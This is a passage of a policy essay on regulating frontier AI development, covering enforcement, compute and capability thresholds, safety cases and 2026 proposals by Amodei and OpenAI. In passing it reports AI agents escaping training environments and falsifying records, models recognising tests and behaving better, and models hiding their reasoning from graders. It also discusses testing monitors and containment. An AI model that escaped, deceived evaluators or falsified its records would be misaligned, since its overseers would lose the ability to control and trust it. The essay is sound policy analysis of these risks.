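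Harm from published weights is hard to undo because the developer can't recall them, which is a good reason to check a model before publication. This supports a rule on training only if the developer might lose control of the model earlier, through theft or escape.

### Whether earlier control works better

There are far fewer developers than users. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten American companies that build frontier systems. They also argue that customers generally cannot detect or correct some faults that can arise in training, such as a tendency to deceive, and that customers may be the people the model deceives.

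Rules on use can also be very burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, seriously considered until March 2025, that would have required written risk plans for AI systems that affect access to jobs, loans and other services. The bill defined a "decision" so broadly that an employer might have needed a plan just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. But this is one badly drafted bill, and other rules on use, such as a law against rejecting insurance claims by algorithm alone, would affect far fewer people.

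A bigger problem for the second premise is that a model can gain abilities after training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman et al., 2026) describes several ways this happens. A user can give the model more computing power while it works on a problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by processing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. A user can also connect the model to tools and other software. Google DeepMind gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and the resulting agent, Big Sleep, was the first of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw.

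A government might also combine a model with resources its developer never had, such as classified data on pathogens. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would have. Even honest testing by the developer can therefore miss what the model will be able to do with such resources.

The paper is mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if regulators did not focus only on developers. Its proposal is moderate, though, because it would keep rules on models and add rules on the systems built from them, AI agents, the companies that provide them and the cloud services that run them.

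The second premise is therefore strongest for theft and for bad tendencies that a model acquires in training. It is weak for discrimination in hiring, where the employer knows what the system is for and the developer usually doesn't. Dangerous biological knowledge falls in between, because a developer can leave it out of the training data but someone with a specialised collection of data can put it back.

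### Whether governments could enforce it

Howard thinks nobody can enforce limits on the computing power used for training. He wrote that in 2023 the world had more computing capacity in gaming machines than in AI, and that volunteers could link their graphics cards to train a model together. Large companies could also afford the roughly $100 million needed to train their own. He concluded that effective limits would require surveillance of every computer.

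The point about large companies doesn't help Howard's case much, because inspectors can check the accounts and visit the data centre of a firm that spends $100 million on training. The point about volunteers is a bigger problem in the long run, but Howard concedes that a volunteer campaign would be hard to organise, and home internet connections are slow compared with the links inside a data centre.

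In a 2026 essay, Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes for himself, is more optimistic about enforcement within one country. Frontier training depends on data centres that use a lot of power and on expensive chips, whose supply chain relies on very few companies at crucial points. He expects that a government would deter most violations at home if it seriously tried to enforce a ban.

He is much less confident about research ideas, which leave fewer physical traces. He cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. A hidden project could continue after the leading developers stop.

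| Hidden project's share of the leaders' computing power | Halvings needed to catch up | Time at 5 months each | Time at 8 months each | Time at 14 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1% | 6.6 | 33 months | 53 months | 93 months |

Progress might slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, or it might speed up if AI did more of the research. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could prevent the most dangerous development for at least a few years, but that a pause of several decades would be much harder. A temporary limit on the largest projects therefore looks easier to enforce than a permanent ban.

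### Reasons for such rules that don't depend on the claim

Someone could consider a frontier model quite safe in the hands of a careful company and still want the law to make the company protect the weights from theft. The weights can be stolen before release, so the duty would have to begin as soon as training produced something worth stealing. European data protection law similarly requires a company to secure its customers' records from the day it collects them, even though a list of addresses is not dangerous by its nature.

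This argument relies on the hazard reading, because it requires that the stolen model be able to do some damage, but not that harm be likely or unavoidable. It justifies less than many supporters of development rules want, since it supports access controls and background checks but not limits on how capable a model may be.

Unequal access is another reason for rules to apply before release. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, note that AI companies seem to use their best models internally for weeks or months before the public gets them. If AI progress became much faster, the same delay could give one company a large lead in hacking or persuasion. That would be a reason to make the company disclose which models it is running, even if they always did as they were told.

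### Accepting the danger and opposing the rules

Howard accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that AI could become powerful enough to be a catastrophic threat, but he thinks this makes rules on development worse.

He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm. If regulators demanded such a guarantee, developers could meet it only by keeping the full model to themselves and selling access to a restricted service. A few companies would then have far more power than everyone else, including the governments that regulate them. The more powerful AI became, the larger this gap would grow, and the harder others would try to close it by bribery, blackmail or theft. A board that licensed development would itself be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

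Howard would rather let everyone have the most powerful models, because most people are not criminals and many would use them for defence. He would regulate high-risk applications, require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure equipment such as DNA printers.

Howard's argument shows that someone can consistently believe powerful AI is dangerous and oppose rules on its development. Whether he is right depends partly on what the rules demand. A regulator could check whether a model's risk is low enough, instead of demanding a guarantee of safety, and let developers publish the weights of models that pass. Power also becomes concentrated without such rules, because few can afford to train these models, and OpenAI and Anthropic choose to keep the weights of their best ones secret. Howard's remedy also gives attackers whatever it gives defenders, which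 is a serious weakness in biology, where defence is slow.

Like Howard, *Keep the Future Human* warns that a handful of companies could absorb most social and economic power. But it argues that nobody should build the most powerful AI, while Howard wants everyone to have it.

### What each view of the danger implies

The table shows what each view suggests if the three extra premises hold. Where they fail, the case for the rules in the last two columns is weaker.

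| View | Rules on use | Checks before release | Conditions on training | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special danger | Yes, much as for other software | Only for products such as medical devices | No | No |
| Hazard only | Yes, where mistakes or misuse would be serious | Yes, if the model has a dangerous ability or its release would be permanent | Security for the weights, and isolation during risky tests | Only for narrow tools with hardly any good use |
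| Danger by default | Yes, but they don't deal with the main danger | Yes, but they come too late for harm inside the company | Yes, with evidence of safety before each more capable stage | Temporarily, if nobody knows how to make the next stage safe |
| Danger by necessity | Only for systems below the dangerous level | Pointless above that level, since no system could deserve to pass | Useful for keeping systems below that level | Yes, for systems above that level |

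Most of the practical disagreement is therefore between people in the middle rows. Someone who holds the hazard view can support substantial regulation of companies' internal work, and someone who holds the default view can oppose a ban if safety research is making progress.

Even the necessity view supports a prohibition only if it would work, because a ban that only careful developers obeyed could leave development to careless ones. *Keep the Future Human* calls superhuman general-purpose AI "inherently uncontrollable" and proposes hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI. It argues that these caps are enforceable because so few companies make the specialised chips. The proposal would still allow powerful systems that do not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence.

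### Regulating applications

In a 2024 opinion piece for TIME, Andrew Ng urged California's governor to veto SB 1047, a bill that would have put duties on the developers of large models. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than its motor, because the motor's maker can't control what others build with it. His newsletter piece *Blenders Versus Bombs* adds that if motor makers had to pay for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful.

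The governor vetoed the bill. AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes his complaint that it took no account of whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments".

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus instead compares AI to explosives in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*. He points out that explosives also have good and bad uses, yet governments don't let people manufacture whatever they want and sell it to anyone.

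Both comparisons work for some uses of AI. A motor contributes little to a bomb because bomb makers can easily find another one, while the explosive causes most of the damage. A model that tidies up a fraudster's letter is like the motor, and one that plans and carries out a whole cyberattack is more like the explosive. How widely Ng's argument applies therefore depends on marginal risk, and it has become less convincing for hacking as models have learned to do more of the work. Motors and explosives don't act on their own, so neither comparison covers the model that breaks into another company during a test.

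Britain has tried to regulate AI mainly through its uses. Ritchie and colleagues report that the government's 2021 strategy listed drawbacks of leaving AI to the existing regulators for each sector, including contradictory rules and overlapping responsibilities. They propose adding a flexible regulator for the development of the most advanced AI, which would fill a gap between sectors without replacing rules on uses such as medicine or banking.

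### Regulating frontier models

The best-known early case for regulating the models themselves is *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers at universities, policy institutes and AI companies. It identifies three problems: dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model once many people have access to it, and capabilities can spread quickly through copying or theft.

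"Frontier AI Regulation" proposes that experts and officials set safety standards, that developers register and report what they are building, and that governments make developers comply. The standards would include risk assessments and scrutiny by outside experts. The results would determine whether a developer may release a model and with what restrictions, if any. For enforcement, the paper considers penalties or a licence for deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier AI.

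Howard objects that the unpredictability of models shows at most that they need testing before people use them, not that developing them is harmful. He is partly right, because unexpected capabilities and misuse by customers are reasons for a check before release. Of the three problems, only the spread of capabilities through theft directly supports duties during development, and it supports security duties more than requiring a licence to train. Reporting can also be useful before release, because a regulator that first hears of a model on the day of release has no time to examine it.

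Howard also notes that many of the contributors had links to OpenAI or Google. Large companies may well find it easier to get a licence than smaller rivals. But a company's interest in a rule isn't evidence of whether the rule would reduce harm, and the paper itself warns about overregulation.

### Regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to regulate large developers as organisations. Whether a company is covered would depend on something like its annual spending on AI research, and the rules would then apply to how it trains, tests, secures and uses all its models.

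They give several examples of risks that rules on single models would miss. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method not yet used in any model. It might fail to vet employees who later sabotage its safety systems. It might let a capable agent that lacks knowledge of dangerous biology work with a weaker model that has it. Testing either model alone would not reveal the risk.

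They compare AI companies with banks rather than drug makers. A drug seldom becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe account risky overnight. Similarly, if hundreds of millions of people and businesses relied on one AI system, a single attack on it could cause failures across the economy. This could happen even if the model couldn't cause a catastrophe by itself, so the argument doesn't depend on AI being dangerous by its nature.

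The approach fits the serious failures of 2026, which concerned isolation, monitoring and the way companies ran their tests. But it would miss a small company that obtained a stolen model or found a much cheaper training method, because the company would spend too little to come under the law. Rules for a large company also don't bind a customer who adds tools to its model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules on particular models and uses will still have a place. They specify who has to comply but leave open how strict the duties should be, and therefore how much a company may develop.

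### What other dangerous fields govern

The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, written for the American government, proposed that an international authority should control uranium and run the most dangerous nuclear plants itself. The report argued that inspecting nationally owned plants would not be enough, because the same plants could serve peaceful and military ends. The Soviet Union did not accept the version the United States presented to the United Nations.

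The largest AI projects, like nuclear ones, need scarce physical equipment. But unlike uranium, a finished model can be copied. AI chips also have many ordinary uses, and nobody can tell beforehand which training run will produce a dangerous model. *Keep the Future Human* and Carlsmith both describe the supply of chips as a way to control AI, but controlling chips is much less useful once copies of a dangerous model exist.

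Governments regulate laboratories that hold dangerous microbes, even though the laboratories don't intend to release them. In 1978, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham caught the disease and died. Pathogen research is a close parallel for harm that starts inside an AI developer, and it supports rules on isolating AI systems and on who may work on them. However, biologists usually know which microbe they are handling and can choose precautions to match, whereas AI developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. An AI system might also look for another way out if its first attempt to escape failed, which a virus can't do.

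Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, explain that the American aviation authority approves an aircraft's design and separately approves the manufacture of copies. Approving copies would mean little for AI, since copies of a model are identical and cost almost nothing. Approving a model's design would be harder than approving an aircraft's, because customers keep adding tools to the model after it has been tested. America created the authority only after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and Mark and Scher doubt that governments could safely wait for a similar disaster before regulating AI.

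Regulators oversee a drug long before anyone can buy it. A company tests it in the laboratory, then on people in several stages, and the regulator keeps watching for side effects after approval. This is the best precedent for requiring evidence from one stage before an AI company can proceed to a more capable or more widely used model. But drug development takes years and its methods change slowly, while new AI models appear every few months. An AI model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better, which a drug can't do.

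Mark and Scher also mention nuclear power stations, which need one permit for construction and another for operation. A construction permit makes sense because engineers can calculate much about a reactor from its plans. Nobody can yet do this for a frontier model, so a regulator deciding whether to approve a training run would have to rely more on the company's precautions than on predictions about the model.

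### Delayed benefits

If AI could cure diseases, a rule that delays it could lead to more deaths. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis in which Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. On the very optimistic assumption that a safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a year of delay is worth it only if it lowers the risk of a fatal AI catastrophe by at least roughly 0.75 percentage points.

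Suppose, using invented figures, that safety research during a pause lowers that risk from 20% to 15% in the first year, to 13% in the second and to 12.5% in the third. The first two years of delay would be worthwhile for people alive today, but the third would not, because it lowers the risk by only half a point. The value of further delay depends on how quickly the risk falls, even if it is very high to begin with.

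Carlsmith gives great weight to future generations. For them, the main risk of delay is that something else, such as nuclear war, destroys humanity first, and he puts the chance of that at about 0.1% a year. By this standard, the third year of delay would also be worthwhile. He concludes that a delay of at least a few years would probably be justified in an ideal world, but he warns supporters against demanding something like a formal proof of safety before ending it.

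Not all rules on development cause such delays. Guarding the weights may cost money without delaying a cure for long, and stricter isolation during tests may even prevent an accident that would have stopped the research.

### Entrenched companies

Ng expects the cost of lawyers and paperwork to burden free, open-source software most. He values open models because academics can study them for flaws and because they compete with large companies' products. Howard adds that a company with a licence can use its best models to build better ones while a newcomer is still waiting for permission.

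Ball and Ramakrishnan would reduce this problem by covering only companies that spend a great deal on AI research. Start-ups would then avoid the burden while they stayed small. This may do less to protect competition at the frontier, because a newcomer that wanted to challenge OpenAI would have to spend enough to be covered. Simple duties to report and to secure model weights would probably deter fewer newcomers than a licence that officials could refuse.

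### Foreign competition

A country that restrains its own companies may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Carlsmith shows that this need not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, though people often describe it as one.

In his example, a government thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction if its own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose, using invented values, that it rates a future led by itself at 100, a future led by its rival at 40, a shared future at 70 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both countries race, each has an even chance of being first.

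| | The rival races | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| This country races | 33 | 50 |
| This country holds back | 16 | 63 |

A government does better to race if its rival races, but to hold back if its rival holds back, because extinction would be so bad. Each government could therefore restrain itself as long as it trusted the other to do the same. The result depends heavily on what governments believe. A government that puts the risk from its own AI at only 20% would race even if its rival held back, because it would expect a payoff of 80 from racing alone, compared with 63 if both held back.

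Secrecy is another problem for international rules, though domestic ones mostly avoid it. A company can show a national regulator secret details of its methods to prove that its next model is safe. An international regulator would have staff from rival countries, and each government would fear that its secrets would leak. Carlsmith thinks this could make it very hard to approve further development under a cooperative agreement. He also worries that authoritarian states could use a pause to catch up.

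He is even more worried that attempts to enforce restraint worldwide could concentrate power, especially if one country used military dominance to stop everyone else. National regulators pose less of this risk, because an agency can stop a project without owning it. America's aviation authority, for example, certifies planes without building any. This answers part of Howard's objection to domestic licensing but is less reassuring about an international system.

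### Limits in American law

Most leading AI companies are American, so American constitutional law affects what rules are possible. Mark and Scher examine a system of government approval for training and releasing models. They think the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, probably covers the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Even if the First Amendment did cover a model, they expect courts to allow an approval system with fair procedures.

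The courts have not settled how far software counts as speech. In the 1990s an academic challenged a rule requiring a licence to export his encryption program, and a district court agreed that the rule restricted his speech. The case never reached the Supreme Court.

Secrecy rules for AI research would face a harder test. America already classifies some nuclear research under its Atomic Energy Act, and Mark and Scher consider this a useful precedent. But a ban on publishing AI research would be a *prior restraint*, a restriction on speech before it takes place. Courts presume such restraints are unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A forecast that some future model might be dangerous may not be enough. Research ideas are therefore hard to control for legal reasons as well as the practical ones Carlsmith gives.

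An agency would also need new powers from Congress, because courts expect Congress to authorise major policies clearly. Even then, agencies may write rules too slowly to keep up with new models. Mark and Scher acknowledge these obstacles, even though they think approval systems are good policy and Scher works at the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded.

### Preparing to restrain development

Governments that are unsure about the danger can prepare to restrain AI development without doing so yet. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes". He thinks governments should be able to slow AI down if the evidence shows that safety requires it, but he accepts that slowing down might sometimes do more harm than good, even while a significant risk remains. He also wants technical safety research to continue during any restraint, because a delay helps little if nobody learns how to make AI safer.

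The Institute for Progress proposes a US programme based on a similar idea. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) responds to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to support tools for "pacing" automated AI development. It finds some evidence that companies are moving towards full automation of AI research, but weaker evidence about how dangerous that would be.

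They recommend policies that focus on serious and irreversible harm, barely slow the spread of existing AI, and would be cheap or useful even if the danger proved small. The policies should also not penalise cautious companies and countries, or create an agency that others are likely to misuse. The 23 resulting proposals include at least $84 million a year for the federal centre that studies AI standards, guidelines for protecting model weights, and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what it is doing.

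The Institute for Progress would apply stronger measures only if a company carried out certain kinds of automated research, which experts would identify in advance as likely to pose severe risks. The government would then encourage the company to move chips and staff to safety research or to new applications of existing AI, so the company could still make progress. People with different predictions about the danger could agree on this rule, because those who expect no danger also expect the rule never to apply.

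This works only if someone notices in time that a company has crossed the line. People who think an AI catastrophe is likely may consider it reckless to wait for a warning that might come too late. Howard's followers could object to the preparations themselves, because equipment for monitoring chips gives governments a power they may keep even if AI turns out to be fairly safe. Carlsmith suggests that international controls could limit abuse of this power by dividing oversight among independent bodies and expiring on a fixed date unless renewed.

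## Writing a rule on development that can be checked

A government that wants to regulate AI development has to decide whom the rule covers, what triggers it, what a company must show, who checks, and what happens if the company falls short. A weak choice on any of these can undermine the rest. For example, an honest safety report does little good if no official has the power to act on it, and officials cannot use that power well unless someone outside the company can tell when it is needed.

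Drafters also have to plan for the possibility that a rule will be wrong. A rule that fits one year's models may cover the wrong ones two years later, and people may not notice unless someone has decided in advance what to look for.

### Counting computation

The most common trigger is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. Engineers estimate it with a short formula:

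training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are roughly the model's weights, and a token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. To process a token, the chips do about two operations for each weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights then takes about four more for each weight.

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the threshold of 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act but below the 10²⁶ used in California, so the training run could trigger duties in the EU but not in California.

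A company knows this figure before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. If 10,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run will take 9 million seconds, or about 104 days. A company that claimed to be training a much smaller model would have to explain why so many chips were in use for so long.

Many recent large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only that fraction. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An official who put the full trillion into the formula would get a figure 20 times too high.

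A bigger problem is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. The table is based on the assumption that efficiency triples every year.

| Years after the first model | Compute needed for the same capability | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 2 | 4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

Tripling every year means the computation needed halves about every 7.6 months, close to the 8-month estimate Carlsmith cites. Over his plausible range of 5 to 14 months, the figure after two years could be from 1.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵. If halving took 14 months, the model would still be just above the European line.

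Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but the rule would soon cover universities and small companies. If they leave the threshold alone, the rule covers more and more unremarkable models as companies build larger ones, and it misses cheap models with the abilities that once worried lawmakers.

The estimate also leaves out several ways of making a model more capable:

- **Reinforcement learning.** The formula is usually applied to pre-training. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model then writes 10 trillion tokens of attempted answers and learns from all of them. Writing takes about two operations per weight for each token, or 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and learning takes another 2.4 × 10²⁵. The total rises to 6.8 × 10²⁵, nearly double. A law can include this work, but only if the drafters think of it.
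- **Distillation.** The company could have the same model write 5 trillion tokens and train a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Training the small model takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP, a fortieth of the original run. Even with the 4 × 10²⁴ spent on writing the text, the total is below both lines, though the small model may have picked up some of the large one's abilities.
- **Computation at run time.** Having the large model write a million tokens to solve one problem takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is tiny next to the training run. But longer work can make up for weaker training, as it did when DeepSeek-V3.2 beat a generally stronger model on several tests.

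An agency could check whether its threshold had failed by testing models just below it every year, including open-weight ones, and comparing them with the models lawmakers originally wanted to cover. If the two groups did equally well at hacking or biology, the threshold would be in the wrong place. Training compute is therefore a poor measure of danger, though it is a good way to choose which models to examine more closely. Amodei used it that way in his June 2026 essay, which proposed mandatory outside testing for models above a compute threshold.

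### Measuring what a model can do

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability that triggers a duty. To set one, someone names the ability, chooses tests for it and decides which results count as reaching the threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High, and also during development for one that reaches Critical.

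A line based on test results tracks the danger more closely than a count of operations does, and a developer can't get a model under it by training more efficiently. But it depends on good tests, and good tests of the most serious abilities are hard to make. Only six of the AISI's hacking problems take an expert eight hours or more. Suppose a law set its line at solving more than half of such problems. A model that solves 60% of them on average would have a 46% chance of solving three or fewer of the six and staying under the line. With 100 problems, the chance would be about 3%. A test also can't distinguish a model that solves nearly every problem in it from a much stronger one.

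A model that recognises a test may also hide an ability or behave better than usual. OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines recommend that developers track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which this blocks further progress, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. This is sensible, but it relies on the model giving some sign that it has recognised the test.

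Timing is the most awkward problem for a rule on development. OpenAI could class GPT-6 Astra as Critical only once the model existed and could be tested, and by then someone could have stolen the weights. A developer can reduce the problem by testing the model during training and acting before it reaches the threshold. For example, if a model's score can rise by 10 points between tests and must not pass 60 without better safeguards, the company has to have those safeguards ready when the score reaches 50. This works only if abilities improve fairly smoothly, and some appear suddenly.

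On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that avoids part of this difficulty. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, want industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman would define the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

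Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Suppose a sentence has four tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model did as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Developers can measure perplexity throughout training, and it tends to improve smoothly, so they can forecast it better than they can forecast hacking ability.

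It has serious faults as a legal standard, though. A second model might cut the same sentence into eight tokens and give the whole sentence the same probability, 1/256. The second model's perplexity would be 2, although it predicted the sentence no better than the first. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that companies can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published figures for its models, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

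The company has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so it wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. This may be the better half of the proposal, because reliable monitoring is easier to check than intelligence. An inspector could plant examples of bad behaviour in a model's records and count how many the monitors catch.

A capability threshold has failed if a model turns out to have had a dangerous ability all along. To find such failures, an agency could require companies to store old versions of their models securely and retest them whenever someone develops a better test or a better way to use a model. Without these checks, people might discover the failure only after an accident.

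### What a company could show before training

In older industries, a company often has to make a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to the decision to develop a system, including designing and training it. The company makes a claim, such as "no agent in this training run can reach the internet", then breaks it into smaller claims and supplies evidence for each.

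Before training there is no model to examine, so most of the evidence has to be about the place where the company will train it.

OpenAI's September guidelines were mostly about this kind of evidence. According to The Indian Express, they had three parts:

- *Alignment training.* Developers should check the training tasks, by hand and with AI agents, for ways to earn a reward by cheating. The automatic graders that score a model's work shouldn't see its written reasoning, because a model that earned rewards for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide what it was doing.
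- *Containment.* Developers should attack their own isolated test environments, using partly trained versions of frontier models, and close any gaps. They should also attack every service the model could touch during training.
- *Monitoring.* A live system should watch for misbehaviour, alert someone on call and automatically pause the run before harm occurs. Developers should store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter, including the agents.

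These measures respond closely to what went wrong in July, when agents got out of their environment and some falsified records. But OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. OpenAI also called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

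By 18 November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announces that it has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI now thinks companies should train frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape the training environment or contact agents they should be isolated from.

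Such tests can give a regulator numbers to check. If 300 independent escape attempts all fail, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%. But with 10,000 agents in a training run, a 1% rate would mean 100 escapes. To be equally confident that the expected number of escapes is below one, the company would need about 30,000 failed attempts. These figures also apply only to attackers as capable as those tested, and the training run is meant to produce a more capable model.

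A company could deal with this by making its case conditional. It might argue that the isolation is strong enough for a model up to a certain level of hacking ability, and promise to test the model regularly and stop the run if the model passes that level. The regulator would then approve one stage at a time, without needing to predict the finished model's abilities. If an agent reached the internet or a monitor missed planted misbehaviour, that would show the case had failed. A good safety case should list such events before the run starts, so that the company can't explain them away later.

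A company can also write a persuasive case for a bad system, which is a strong reason to have someone else review it. OpenAI's decisions may go to its own Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz wrote that fully implementing the September plan would put the industry "miles ahead" of its position at the time, though he didn't know whether that would be enough. He also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to form a standards body by early 2027. A common standard would make safety cases easier to compare, but a body founded by the companies would not be much of an outside check.

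### How Amodei's proposals changed between June and November

In June, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and asked for a regulator that could keep unsafe models off the market. He thought more aggressive rules might be needed once AI looked more like nuclear material, but he didn't want lawmakers to go further than the evidence supported.

By September Amodei had changed his mind about the pace of development. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. One reason he gave was that AI progress had accelerated since the summer. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes a system of checkpoints he suggested, in which a model that reached a capability threshold could not advance without evidence that it had specific safety properties.

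Amodei (2026) turned this into five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier itself. The details in the right-hand column come from Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

| Choice | Amodei's proposal in June | Amodei's proposal in November |
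|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above a compute threshold | Companies at or near the frontier |
| What triggers a duty | The training compute of a model | The start of training, the start of internal use, release, and crossing a capability threshold |
| What the company must show | Test results on hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, plus good security for the weights | Assessments of alignment, monitoring and security, test results, and safety that keeps up with capability |
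| Who checks | A government agency or authorised private testers | The same, plus outside evaluators with access like an employee's |
| What happens on failure | The government can block or reverse the release | The authorities can also block training or internal use |

The biggest change is in the last row. Under the June proposal, OpenAI could have kept running GPT-6.1 Astra internally for as long as it liked, whatever the testers found. The November proposal would let an authority stop that.

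Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power, and he would let a qualified agency set them. He names the federal centre for AI standards as a candidate but proposes no threshold values. Choosing those values is the hardest part of the job, and the agency would face the problems of saturated tests and late measurement. Amodei has also welcomed OpenAI's work on perplexity as a step towards a common measure.

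### The waiting period

The most specific of the five principles is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor. The wait would apply only to much more capable models and would exempt safety work, and the agency could extend it.

This would delay a company by less than the full length of the wait, because its researchers could keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work *k* times as fast as the old one. In a wait of *W* days, they do work that would have taken *W*/*k* days with the new model, so they lose *W* × (1 − 1/*k*) days.

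| Length of wait | New model makes research 20% faster | Twice as fast | Five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.3 days lost | 7 days lost | 11 days lost |
| 60 days | 10 days lost | 30 days lost | 48 days lost |
| 90 days | 15 days lost | 45 days lost | 72 days lost |

The calculation leaves out a lot, such as work that only the new model could do. But it supports Amodei's comparison with a control rod in one respect, because the wait delays research only a little when AI adds little to it, and much more when each model greatly speeds up work on the next. The delay can never exceed the length of the wait, however, so a fixed wait would become less effective at slowing development if companies began to train new generations very quickly. An agency would then have to lengthen the wait.

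Anthropic's own trial of a 14-day wait covers only models that advance the frontier and exempts safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time. Amodei thinks even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Diario TI notes that he presents these measures as experiments and makes no permanent commitment to them.

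Postponing pre-training is a larger step, at least on paper. Anthropic denies that any security incident prompted the delay. Mynavi News reports that small-scale research has continued, so the delay applies to the big training run and not to all work on capabilities. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic has also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

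Outsiders can verify very little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on a personal blog, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The best evidence for the delay is the company's October share prospectus, which mentioned a postponement of more than a month. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches believes that something was postponed. There is no similar evidence for the 14-day wait. The essay suggests that an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety research, but, as Tech Trenches complains, it doesn't mention anyone checking the 14 days or recording which jobs used the new model.

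A legal version could fix this by requiring a protected log of every job the new model does and letting inspectors sample the log. A breach would then show up as capability work in the log, or as changes to the next model that nobody could trace to a person or an older model. Without the log, outsiders might see only that the next model had arrived suspiciously early.

### Defining recursive self-improvement in law

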